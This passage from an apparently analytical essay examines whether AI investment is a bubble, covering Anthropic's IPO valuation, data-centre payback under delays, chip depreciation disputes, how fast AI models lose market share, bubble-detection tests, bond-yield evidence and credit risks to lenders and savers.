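Anthropic's claim about recursive self-improvement (RSI) deserves the most scrutiny. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as making RSI the core of its business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. In November, according to Rijo, the company added that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic lists this as a risk because meeting the definition would trigger extra safety rules, but an investor could also read it as a reason to buy. Anthropic's internal figures don't establish that the process will sustain itself, so investors who paid a price that assumed a fast takeoff went beyond the evidence, though nobody has measured how many did.

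Hype could also be sustaining demand among customers, and the evidence on this is more worrying. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that the consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and found that after they had invested in AI "the value didn't arrive". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called companies' concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". An economist quoted in Ma's *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case* (2026) expects firms to become more reluctant to pay because the benefits have been slow to appear. Baker argues that people are overwhelmingly adopting cheap or free AI, such as a Meta app that Americans downloaded almost 11 million times in 40 days.

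Anthropic's accounts contradict the strong form of Baker's argument, since businesses paid it most of $17 billion in a single quarter, months after Bain's survey. The accounts can't show whether those businesses got enough value for what they paid. Some may be paying for AI because their competitors do, or because their executives believe what they have heard about it. In the accounts, they would look the same as firms that have saved millions. Most customers can cut their use straight away if they decide they have overpaid, but Anthropic would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft for the computers.

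## How long the assets last and what they must earn

Unlike railway track or fibre, the computers that Anthropic rents have to earn back their owners' investment within a few years, so the return on a data centre depends heavily on how soon customers arrive.

### What a late start costs

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres, with $60 billion going to servers that last five years and $40 billion to buildings and power equipment that last 20 years. Its investors require a return of 10% a year. This split is realistic, since Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that short-lived assets, mainly processors, made up about two thirds of its capital expenditure.

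An asset that costs *C*, lasts *L* years and starts earning *D* years late must earn the following amount in each remaining year, where *r* is the required return:

*C* × *r* / ((1 + *r*)<sup>−*D*</sup> − (1 + *r*)<sup>−*L*</sup>)

Earnings here are the cash left after electricity, staff and other running costs. If customers arrive in the first year, the servers must earn $15.8 billion a year and the buildings $4.7 billion, about $20.5 billion in total. If customers arrive two years late, the servers have only three years left and must earn $29.2 billion a year. The buildings still have 18 years left, so the amount they must earn rises only to $5.9 billion a year, which brings the total to about $35 billion.

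| Server life | Needed each year if earnings start on time | One year late | Two years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $28.8 billion | $43.3 billion | $85.8 billion |
| 4 years | $23.6 billion | $31.8 billion | $47.7 billion |
| 5 years | $20.5 billion | $26.1 billion | $35.1 billion |
| 6 years | $18.5 billion | $22.7 billion | $28.8 billion |
| 8 years | $15.9 billion | $18.8 billion | $22.6 billion |

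After a two-year delay, a company whose servers last eight years needs only slightly more revenue than it would with five-year servers and no delay. If the servers last only three years, almost no plausible revenue would repay their cost after the same delay.

The company could also construct the buildings first and buy the servers only when customers appear. A two-year delay would then raise the required earnings to $21.7 billion instead of $35 billion. Waiting to buy servers is hard, though, when builders fear that a rival with spare capacity will take the customers.

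The large hyperscalers plan to spend roughly $730 billion in 2026. Assuming all of it follows the pattern of the example, that spending would have to earn about $150 billion a year if customers came on time, and about $256 billion a year if they came two years late. In the third quarter, the annualized revenue of the three big cloud businesses was about $156 billion higher than a year earlier. Running costs still have to come out of that increase, but it excludes whatever Meta gains from better advertising.

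### Chips that wait for electricity

A server can also sit idle, even when demand is strong, because its data centre has no power yet. It still becomes obsolete as fast as a busy one, since chip designers keep releasing better chips. For a server with a five-year life, one idle year raises what it must earn in each remaining year by nearly a third.

Electricity could well become harder to get. Wang and Chen cite an International Energy Agency projection that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. But Microsoft said that over the year to June 2026 it had nearly halved the time between receiving AI chips and putting them to work in its largest regions. It didn't give the actual times, so outsiders can't calculate what the remaining delay costs.

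A shortage of electricity can also lead owners to retire chips that still work. Suppose a site has a fixed power supply and its old chips earn $8 million a year. New chips drawing the same power would earn $20 million a year. If they cost $40 million and last five years, repaying that at 10% takes $10.6 million a year, which leaves $9.4 million, more than the old chips earn. The owner should therefore scrap the old chips, though with spare electricity it would run both. But while new chips elsewhere lack power, owners of old chips that already have it face less competition and can charge more.

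### The dispute over chip lifetimes

Companies spread the cost of a server over its expected useful life, usually in equal amounts, and call each year's share depreciation. If $60 billion of servers is spread over five years, the expense is $12 billion a year. Over six years it is $10 billion, so reported profit is $2 billion a year higher even though the servers are the same.

Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, reports that the large technology companies lengthened these depreciation lives from three or four years to five or six. Filings collected by Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, show that Microsoft, Alphabet and the chip-rental firm CoreWeave use six years. In early 2025, Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon cut the life of some equipment from six years to five,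 citing the faster pace of AI development.

According to CFO Dive, Microsoft will also assume from its 2027 financial year that data centres and offices last 25 years instead of 15, based on its "operating history and expected use of these assets". Fortune (2026) noted that the change causes Microsoft's forecast to understate its capital expenditure. This is probably because American accounting rules treat a lease as a purchase if it covers most of a building's life, and a 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one. In the worked example, the longer life would lower the required earnings by less than $1 billion a year, so the change affects comparisons of Microsoft's reported spending over time more than the return on its buildings.

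In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the hyperscalers of overstating how long their equipment will last. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that it would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

Cooper is not persuaded, partly because a useful life depends on the owner's plans as well as on the machine. A company with $60 billion of new servers should record $10 billion of depreciation a year whether it sells them for half price after three years or runs them for six years until they are worthless. A company that exaggerates useful lives also has to record the missing expense eventually. Amazon had to record about $920 million of extra charges when it decided to retire some equipment early.

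Burry's accusation of fraud looks weak, since the companies publish the useful lives they assume, though he could still be right that those lives are too long. Depreciation only determines when a company reports a cost it has already paid, so even a perfect schedule would not show whether buying the chips was wise. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) similarly argues that just because old chips still work does not mean the accounts are right or the investment earns enough.

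Under an accounting rule that Rajgopal describes, American companies can avoid writing down equipment that won't earn the required return. They test for a write-down by adding up the cash they expect from the equipment, without discounting for delay. If a company expects $61 billion over five years from servers that cost $60 billion, it writes nothing down. At a required return of 10%, however, that cash was worth only about $46 billion when the company bought the servers.

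### Old chips, rents and resale prices

GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, last longer than either side assumes, according to *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026). Google's cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after Nvidia launched them, and Microsoft had retired the V100 after eight. Both companies retired the chips for reasons other than failure.

Too few AI chips break down for physical failure to be what limits their life. At an American university computing centre, technicians had to replace only 0.4% of one generation of chips a year and 0.8% of the next. The second rate rests on about two replacements, but it is far below the 9% a year that critics often claim. Their figure comes from a Meta training run on 16,384 chips, in which faults in chips or their memory stopped the work 220 times in 54 days. Zeoli points out that these were interruptions,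 most of which end with a restart.

The retirement dates are weaker evidence than they look, because Zeoli counts from each chip's launch. If a cloud company bought a chip three years after launch and retired it eight years after launch, the chip served for only five years. A company may also keep renting out an old chip for little more than the cost of its electricity, which is sensible once it owns the chip but does very little to recover the purchase price.

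Rents and resale prices would be better evidence, because they show what an old chip can still earn. But as Rajgopal says, the market for used AI chips is thin, and its prices swing with shortages and gluts. Anthropic's willingness to pay well above its usual rate for computing at short notice in 2026 suggests that owners of working machines could rent them out profitably that year, but it is weak evidence about rents after a shortage ends. Chip makers' resale guarantees suggest that lenders also have doubts about the chips' later value.

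Zeoli makes a better criticism of the accounts than Burry does. He doesn't think six years is too long, but he argues that a chip earns most of its money early, while the accounts spread its cost evenly. Economic depreciation, the rate at which an asset loses earning power, is therefore much faster than reported depreciation in the first years. Suppose the $60 billion of servers earn 30% less each year over a five-year life. To return 10%, they must earn $26.8 billion in the first year, falling to $6.4 billion in the fifth. With depreciation of $12 billion a year, the company reports a profit of $14.8 billion in the first year and a loss of $5.6 billion in the last, even though the investment returned the 10% investors required. Reported profits are most overstated in a boom, when most servers are new.

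Delay also costs more when earnings fall over time. If the same servers start two years late, they must earn about $39 billion in their first year of use, compared with $29 billion if earnings are level.

### How quickly AI models lose their customers

A trained model doesn't wear out, so it loses value only when customers prefer something else. Zhang and colleagues measured how fast this happens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers buy access to models from nearly every developer. They rebuilt weekly records from February 2024 to October 2026, multiplied each model version's use by its posted price, and calculated its share of all paid revenue. Each version does not change after release, so any lasting fall in its share reflects the alternatives available to customers.

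The study followed 62 frontier model versions, which ranked in the top tenth for ability at launch. Zhang and colleagues started counting four weeks after launch, to give customers time to adopt each version. The median version lost half of its revenue share over the next twelve weeks. It had lost three quarters after twenty weeks and 96% after a year. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reached 18% of the market but was below 1% a year after launch.

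To find out where the lost share went, Zhang and colleagues assumed that versions more than six months old with unchanged prices remained as attractive as before, so any fall in their combined share had to come from better alternatives. On this measure, rivals' newer models accounted for about four fifths of the share a frontier version lost in its first year. The developer's own newer models accounted for between a tenth and a third, depending on how loyal customers are to one developer, and price cuts had almost no effect. The estimate for rivals is uncertain because it is based on 28 versions that were still on sale after a year. It falls to about half if the comparison uses only versions at least a year old.

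Zhang and colleagues also derive a formula for the speed of the decline:

rate of loss = θ × (1 − *s*) × *g*

Here θ measures how strongly buyers respond to differences in ability, *s* is the version's own market share, and *g* is how fast the alternatives improve. The estimates are 2.74 for θ, 0.016 for *s* and 1.03 a year for *g*, which give a rate of 2.78. After a year the version would keep *e*<sup>−2.78</sup>, or about 6%, of its share. If AI progress halved, it would keep about 25%. A slowdown would disappoint people who had paid for rapid progress, but it would let each model earn for longer.

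The decline varies widely by use. A frontier version lost half its share of programming work in nine weeks, of legal work in 22, and of role-play in 29, while its share of translation didn't fall at all. Programming makes up half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies, so the overall figure mostly reflects programming.

Revenue fell much less than revenue share because the OpenRouter market grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year. The median version still on sale after a year was earning only 8% less than at the start. But OpenRouter grew faster than the largest developers. If it had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, the fall would have been 67 to 78%. If growth stopped, a 96% loss of share would mean a 96% loss of revenue.

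OpenRouter's customers also switch unusually easily. Large companies with negotiated contracts don't buy there, and they probably switch more slowly because they have to test each new model first. The data also excludes developers' own chatbots, which usually move all their users to a new model on the day of its release. The rate therefore probably overstates how quickly large companies switch and may understate how quickly chatbot users do.

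Chips don't necessarily lose value as fast as models do, because a chip that served last year's model can serve this year's. A developer also keeps part of the value of what it spent on an old model, since it reuses the data, methods and trained staff for the next one. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead in ability shrinks by roughly 40 to 50% a year.

However, a version has to sell well almost immediately to repay its own training cost. Zhang and colleagues assume that 60% of revenue is left after the cost of serving customers, and that the market grows about three- to fourfold a year. Under these assumptions, a version that cost $1 billion to train would need annualized revenue of $2.6 to $3.1 billion within about a month of launch. That was a lot for any developer in mid-2025, but it is less than 4% of Anthropic's revenue run rate in November 2026. A leading developer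 can now meet this condition fairly easily, as long as it keeps releasing models that customers prefer.

### More use and less profit

Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a given level of AI ability falls by about 71% a year. Developers release new models that do more for the money and rarely cut the price of existing ones. Customers then move to the new models.

If the price of a task falls by 70%, use has to more than triple for sellers to take in as much as before. Use has often grown by more than that, as it did on Amazon's Bedrock service. But demand and revenue can both reach record levels while the return on each chip falls. Suppose use rises tenfold while the price falls by 70%, so the industry's revenue triples. If the industry now has five times as many chips, each one brings in 40% less.

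Whether a chip earns less depends on why the price fell. If better software lets the same chip do more than three times as much work, its owner can accept a 70% lower price and still earn as much. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has argued that software can keep old hardware productive for longer, and Microsoft reported that its systems were handling four times as much work for its Copilot assistants as at the start of the year. But if competing companies all make similar improvements, competition will push the price down and customers will get most of the benefit.

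New hardware can lower the price of computing without benefiting the owners of older chips. Microsoft says its Maia 200 chip delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the newest other hardware it uses. If that figure covers all costs, a company renting out such chips could charge 23% less for the same work and earn the same return. Owners of older chips would have to match that price or lose customers, unless computing was so scarce that customers took whatever was available.

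Chip designers are in the safest position, because they get paid before anyone knows whether a chip will earn back its cost. Wang and Chen report that Nvidia had revenue of $81.6 billion in one quarter of 2026, $75.2 billion of it from data centres. Model developers are more exposed to competition. The number of Microsoft's cloud customers building with models from several developers grew fivefold between the start of 2026 and July. Nadella told investors that in Microsoft's new system "every model is substitutable".

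Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers invest less in better models than would be best for society. A developer that improves its model takes some profit from rivals, which adds nothing for society, but it also gives customers benefits they don't pay for. The profit taken from rivals is only about three quarters of those unpaid benefits, so the developer gains less from the improvement than society does. The calculation leaves out any harm AI does to third parties and holds rivals' strategies fixed, though a separate simulation in which rivals could respond also suggested that developers invest too little.

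This shouldn't reassure investors. Society would want more investment because customers receive so much that they don't pay for, and a developer can't use that benefit to repay its lenders.

### A model in which diffusion causes the bust

Slow diffusion damages returns in the worked example, but *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which fast diffusion damages them. An AI winter is a period when interest in AI and funding for it collapse, as happened in the 1980s. Roman and Bertolotti use "diffusion" more narrowly than the spread of AI through the economy. They mean that growth in one technology enlarges the market for related ones, as better AI models enlarge the market for chips.

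Their model links ten technologies, each related to about five of the others. For each technology, four quantities change over time:

- Change in supply = *b* × investment − *d* × supply.
- Change in demand = *r* × demand × (1 − demand / market size) − α × supply × demand.
- Change in investment = α × supply × demand − *c* × investment.
- Change in market size = σ × (demand for related technologies − own demand), or zero if that is negative.

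Sales satisfy demand for a while and attract investment, and α sets the strength of both effects. Investment adds to supply only gradually, so supply can keep growing after demand starts to fall. Investment then dwindles, supply shrinks, demand recovers and the cycle begins again. The speed of diffusion is σ.

With α and σ both at 0.001, the ten technologies settle down after one overshoot. When Roman and Bertolotti raise σ to 0.005 and change nothing else, irregular booms and busts appear and generally get bigger until demand collapses to zero. A single technology with a fixed market would need α above about 0.005 to cycle at all. Diffusion may matter because, by their formula, this threshold falls in proportion as the market grows. In a market five times as large, investors who react to sales exactly as before will therefore cause a cycle.

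The same formula has a consequence for short-lived chips. If supply decays twice as fast, the threshold roughly doubles, which makes cycles less likely.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that all ten technologies are identical, that market size can grow but never shrink, and that demand returns by itself after buyers have satisfied it. It has no prices, profits or debt, and its investors react to past sales without looking ahead. A builder that signed customers to long contracts before ordering chips would not behave like these investors.

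Roman and Bertolotti chose the numbers to illustrate how the model can behave and did not fit them to data on AI. As evidence for the model, they compare its booms and busts with similar-looking ones in the trading of NFTs (digital certificates of ownership), but many other models could produce a similar pattern. The model shows that a boom can end in a bust even if the technology works and its market keeps growing. It can't show how likely that is for AI, because nobody has measured α or σ for the AI industry.

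## What share prices and credit markets show

Market prices are worth consulting because investors put their own money behind their guesses about what AI will earn. But a steep rise in price can't prove a bubble by itself. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) quotes the economist Eugene Fama's definition of a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". Fama doubts that anyone has found a reliable way to spot one in advance. Part of the difficulty is what Wang and Chen call the joint-test problem, that any test of whether a price is too high also tests the researcher's own estimate of what the asset is worth.

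A standard formula for valuing a share shows how much depends on that estimate:

value = next year's dividend / (required return − growth rate of dividends)

If a share pays a $1 dividend that grows 5% a year, it is worth $20 to an investor who requires a 10% return. If the dividend grows 7% a year, the share is worth $33. At a price of $33, an investor who expects 5% growth will think the share is overpriced by two thirds, while one who expects 7% will think the price is fair. They disagree about growth over several decades, and neither can prove the other wrong.

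### How a boom and bust can be rational

Uncertainty can raise the value of a share even when expected growth stays the same. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) gives an example with the same formula. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, it averages 5%, but the share is worth $11 at 1% growth and $100 at 9%, or $55.56 on average. If the chance of high growth slips from 50% to 40%, the value falls to $46.67, so a modest change of opinion moves the price a lot. The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi put figures for Nasdaq companies into a model of this kind and got prices fairly close to those of the late 1990s.

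The example exaggerates the effect because it assumes that 9% growth could last forever. If the uncertainty lasts ten years and dividends then grow by 5% a year either way, the share is worth about $20.90, hardly more than the $20 it would be worth without any uncertainty. Uncertainty about AI can therefore justify very high prices only if a winning company might keep growing unusually fast for decades.

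Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, explain why such prices might later fall without anyone having been foolish. In their model a few small firms start using a new technology, and nobody knows how much it would raise productivity if the whole economy adopted it. People learn by watching those firms. The economy switches only if the expected gain in yearly productivity is at least

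−log(1 − κ) / *A* + ½ × (γ − 1) × *A* × σ²

Here κ is the share of capital that switching uses up, γ measures how much people dislike risk, σ is the remaining uncertainty about the gain, and *A* is roughly the number of years left to enjoy it. If κ is 10%, *A* is 20 and γ is 4, the expected gain must be at least 0.8 percentage points a year when σ is 1 percentage point, and at least 1.7 when σ is 2.

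At first, a failure of the technology would hurt only a few small firms. Investors with varied holdings can ignore that risk, so they pay high prices, and good news about productivity pushes prices higher. But the same news makes it more likely that the whole economy will switch to the technology. A disappointment would then hurt every firm and everyone's income. Investors can't spread that risk, so they demand a higher return. Raising the required return from 10% to 12% cuts the value of the $20 share to $14.29, even if its expected dividends stay the same. Eventually this effect outweighs the good news and prices fall.

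Nobody in the model could have made money by predicting the fall. Most new technologies never reach large-scale adoption, and investors don't know whether a technology will reach it while it is still spreading. Historians later pick out the technologies that succeeded, which are the ones whose share prices rose and then fell.

Pástor and Veronesi tested the model on American railways before the Civil War and on the internet. Between 1997 and 2002, the Nasdaq index became twice as sensitive to movements in the whole market and its volatility tripled, as the model predicts. But two cases are limited evidence, and the model can't account for the false claims about internet traffic that misled telecom investors.

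In the model, share prices rise and fall most steeply when uncertainty is high and adoption is fast. If AI takes decades to spread, rational learning should produce a milder boom and bust. People who expect both slow diffusion and a violent crash would therefore need some other explanation for the crash, such as speculation or too much debt.

### What usually follows a steep rise

Greenwood and colleagues took up Fama's challenge with data on American industries going back to 1926. They looked for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases, and in 21 of them prices fell by 40% or more within the next two years.

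| Rise over two years, beyond the market's | Chance of a 40% fall in the next two years |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 53% |
| 150% | 80% |

Yet Fama was right that such industries did not, on average, earn unusually low returns afterwards. Both findings can be true because the survivors did so well. If half of the industries lose 40% and the other half gain 70%, the average return is 15%. Health-care shares, for example, more than doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by over 65% a year for three more years.

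Investors who sold early missed gains even in the cases that ended in a crash. Prices peaked on average six months after the industry first met the definition, and rose another 30% in the meantime. An investor who correctly identified a bubble and bet against it could have run out of money before the crash.

Greenwood and colleagues also found features that distinguished the run-ups that crashed: rising volatility, accelerating prices, heavy sales of new shares, and bigger gains for younger firms than for older ones. Revenue growth did not distinguish them in the American data, which weakens the argument that AI companies' shares are safe because their revenue is growing fast.

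At least one warning sign is present now. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 was the largest stock-market debut in history, taking the record from SpaceX, another company that builds AI data centres (Combs 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). The crash rates are harder to apply, because they describe whole industries with at least ten firms, not single companies such as Nvidia. The 40 cases are also not independent, since four of them belong to the dot-com boom. I would take the 53% to mean that a crash after such a rise is about as likely as not.

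### Tests for explosive prices

Another approach ignores what a company is worth and looks only at how its share price moves. Since a bubble has to keep growing to survive, prices in one should rise at an increasing pace. Statisticians look for this by estimating how today's price depends on yesterday's:

today's price = constant + δ × yesterday's price + short-term adjustments + random shock

If δ is 1, the price wanders with no tendency to accelerate, which is normal for share prices. If δ is above 1, each rise tends to make the next one larger. At 1.01 a day, for example, a price doubles in about 70 trading days. The researcher estimates δ from an early stretch of prices, then estimates it again as each day is added. The researcher dates the start of an episode to when the evidence that δ is above 1 passes a threshold.

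*Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) improves on a well-known 2011 version of this test. The 2011 version assumes constant price volatility, so it can mistake a turbulent period for an explosive one. It flags all but Tesla among twelve large technology and chip companies from 2022 to 2026. It also flags ten of the eleven it could cover from 2018 to 2020, which makes it nearly useless for telling companies apart.

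The new test allows volatility to change, and Sarkar and Wells count an episode only if it lasts at least two months. They found no explosive period in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026, although the same method identifies one from April 1995 to September 2000. They did find explosive periods for six of the twelve companies. Nvidia's ended in 2024, but those of Alphabet, TSMC and the memory maker Micron began in September or October 2025 and were still going when the data ended in early 2026.

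Some of these results could be due to chance. The threshold allows a 10% error rate, so twelve companies should produce about one false alarm even if none is in a bubble. Six is far more than one, but AI shares rise and fall together, so false alarms would tend to come in groups. Only Micron was clearly explosive by a stricter standard, a 95% confidence interval for δ.

The test also leaves out earnings. If a company's expected profits accelerate, its share price should too. Micron makes a kind of memory that AI chips need, which has been very scarce, and Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year. The episodes show where prices rose unusually fast, but an analyst would still have to check whether profits could explain the rise.

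The finding of no bubble in the Nasdaq deserves similar caution, because the test would not flag an index that is far too high but has stopped accelerating. In simulations, Sarkar and Wells' method detected between 64% and 98% of the bubbles built into the data, so it can miss a real one. Still, the result is decent evidence against a market-wide mania like that of the late 1990s, at least up to early 2026.

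### Working backwards from Anthropic's share price

An investor can ask what a company would have to achieve to justify its share price, rather than estimate what the company is worth. Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at $97. The offer price of $83 had valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and the same share count gives a value of about $1.76 trillion at the closing price. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower figure for the same price, which implies a smaller share count.

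For investors to earn 10% a year, Anthropic's value has to grow from $1.76 trillion to $4.56 trillion in ten years. If investors then pay 20 times earnings, Anthropic needs a yearly profit of $228 billion. If it keeps 30% of its revenue as profit, it needs revenue of about $760 billion a year. Its revenue would have to grow by 25% a year for ten years from its November run rate of $81 billion.

| Change to the assumptions | Revenue needed in ten years | Growth needed each year |
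|---|---|---|
| None | $760 billion | 25% |
| Company worth $1.3 trillion today | $560 billion | 21% |
| Investors pay 30 times earnings | $510 billion | 20% |
| 2% more shares each year | $930 billion | 28% |
| Profit margin of 20% | $1,140 billion | 30% |
| Required return of 15% | $1,190 billion | 31% |

Growth of 25% a year would be a sharp slowdown for Anthropic, whose revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter alone. If revenue doubled in the first year and rose by half in the second, growth of 15% a year after that would be enough to reach $760 billion. But that is about 1.7 times the combined revenue of Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses. If Anthropic had a third of the market, AI developers as a group would need revenue of $2.3 trillion a year. That is more than 7% of today's American GDP, though the revenue would come from customers around the world.

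This requires firms to hand far more work to AI within ten years and to keep paying well for it, but it does not require recursive self-improvement (RSI). At present, people use AI for most of the work in very few tasks. The profit margin may be harder to achieve than the growth, because customers switch models easily and prices fall quickly.

If slow diffusion meant that Anthropic took twenty years instead of ten to reach the same revenue, the same calculation would value it at about $680 billion today, or $37 a share. This estimate is somewhat too low because it ignores cash the company could pay out before then. Even so, someone who accepts the normal technology thesis and expects change to take decades should hesitate to pay $97, unless they think Anthropic will be among the first to benefit.

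The first day of trading also suggests that the share price follows any such forecast only loosely. The shares opened at $111.50, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Tops $2 Trillion Market Cap After IPO Debut* (2026). By the close, the revenue needed in ten years' time to justify the price had fallen by more than $110 billion.

### Whether interest rates reflect advanced AI

Share prices mix expectations about AI with expectations about particular companies. Interest rates on government bonds depend less on who wins, so economists have looked there for signs that investors expect AI to transform the economy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard theory, which in simplified form is

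real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × growth in consumption

People who expect to be much richer or to die soon have less reason to save. When people save less, there is less money to lend and interest rates rise. If γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer, is 2, then a rise in expected growth from 2% to 7% should raise the interest rate by ten percentage points. Chow and colleagues pointed out that inflation-adjusted interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either advanced AI was unlikely to arrive within those decades or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would.

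*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how bond yields moved around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. On the simple theory, they should rise when a new model is better than people expected. The falls came mainly around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

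Thirty releases are a small sample, and yields began falling before the release dates, perhaps because outsiders had already tried the models. But Andrews and Farboodi compared the falls with those around other dates, and dropping any one, two or three releases did not remove the pattern. Bond investors do seem to react to AI news. It is much less clear what they are thinking, since at least four explanations fit:

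- Investors became gloomier about growth, or less worried about an extreme outcome. With γ at 2, the average release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points.
- The gains go mostly to people who own shares, while others fear for their incomes and buy safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate still falls to near zero.
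- Wealthy households receive most of the gains and save much of them, which raises demand for bonds.
- Faster growth makes government debt safer. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt, because tax revenue would rise much more than spending. They acknowledge that Congress might give the money away in tax cuts.

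Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell after companies released closed models but rose after they released open ones, which anyone can download and modify. The total effect of AI news on yields may therefore be smaller than the first study suggests.

Interest rates are no longer low either. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, notes that government bond yields in several advanced economies had reached their highest level in nearly two decades. The Bank mainly blames energy prices, expected central-bank rates and worries about public debt, but adds that AI investment may be raising real interest rates by increasing the demand for capital. That could happen even if the investment turns out to be a mistake. High yields today are therefore as hard to interpret as low yields were in 2023.

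Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, try to infer expectations from technology companies' spending. They ask how large a productivity boom would justify that spending, then allow for further booms of the same size. Their scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to American GDP by 2030. Expected long-run growth rises to about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point, presumably because people also save more when the future is so uncertain. If that is right, bond yields might barely move even if investors expected a transformation.

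Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* points out that the calculation assumes AI companies have accurate expectations. It therefore can't help decide whether there is a bubble. Applying the same method to Britain in 1846 would have produced a forecast of enormous rail traffic, based on the railway companies' spending.

### The sell-offs of autumn 2026

Chinese AI shares have already crashed. Sterling (2026) reports in *Bubble or Boom?* that the STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, fell about 40% from its midyear peak by late October 2026, a loss of roughly $480 billion. The broader CSI 300 index fell 8.5% in October, its worst month in more than a decade.

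A fall of that size would count as a crash in Greenwood and colleagues' study, but it doesn't prove that the earlier prices were a bubble. If investors had learned that Chinese AI companies would earn 40% less than expected, a 40% fall would be justified. To tell whether it was, one would need to know how far profit forecasts for those companies fell over the same months. The sell-off shows that AI shares can lose 40% of their value while the technology keeps improving. The large American companies kept to their spending plans in the same weeks.

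In the week of Anthropic's debut, companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), though prices later partly recovered. The loss was about 13% of a year's American GDP. The Bank of England found that some hedge funds had made it worse by cutting their borrowing, but that the damage to other markets was limited. This is fairly good evidence that shareholders can absorb a large loss on AI without a financial crisis, at least when the loss is brief and lenders are still being repaid.

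### What lenders charge, and who would lose

Lenders have less to gain from a boom than shareholders do, because they can receive at most what they are owed, so they should pay closer attention to what could go wrong. A credit spread is the extra interest a company pays compared with a safe government. If lenders expect to lose 60% of their money in a default, a spread of one percentage point covers a yearly chance of default of about 1.7%.

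The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) described credit spreads as compressed by historical standards, which means lenders in general were charging little extra interest for the risk of default. The Edge Singapore reported, however, that the Bank saw early warning signs in the price of insurance against default by companies that relied on debt to build for AI. That pattern fits the companies' accounts, in which the specialist builders look much weaker than the hyperscalers. Low spreads are weak evidence of safety, because they were also low in early 2007, shortly before a financial crisis.

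Since then the borrowing has grown a lot. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. In November 2026 the Bank called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one market was becoming more likely to spread to others. It still considered AI shares expensive after their recent falls, according to CFi.CN's *英国央行警示AI借贷激增加剧全球金融风险* (2026).

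According to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026), Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said AI investment could go wrong if markets overvalue the returns, profits arrive late, or the public loses trust in AI. Late profits are to be expected under the normal technology thesis, and they could cause defaults even if AI eventually earned everything investors hoped for.

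Shareholders would lose first, including many people who never chose to invest in AI. The twelve companies Sarkar and Wells studied were worth about $25 trillion in March 2026, so they make up a large part of many pension and index funds. The Bank has warned that a sharp fall in share prices could reduce the wealth of British households.

Lenders would lose money next if the builders' income failed to cover their debts. The Federal Reserve found that life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private lenders hold the riskier debt. This suggests that savers and policyholders would bear more of the early losses than bank depositors, though banks are exposed too.

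A fall in AI shares could also hurt people with no stake in AI, because investors who have borrowed money may have to sell other assets. Suppose a hedge fund has $10 million of its own money and $40 million of loans, and puts half of the total into AI shares and half into government bonds. If the shares fall by 10%, it loses $2.5 million. To get back to owing four dollars for each dollar of its own, it has to sell $10 million of assets and repay loans with the proceeds. It will probably sell some of the government bonds, because they are easy to sell. If many funds do this at once, bond prices fall and governments have to pay more to borrow. The Bank says rising public debt has already left governments less able to respond to a crisis.

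## How past forecasts of AI progress and of a bust have fared

A share price combines many people's forecasts, and nobody can separate them. But researchers, investors and critics have also published their own forecasts, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to compare these forecasts with what happened.

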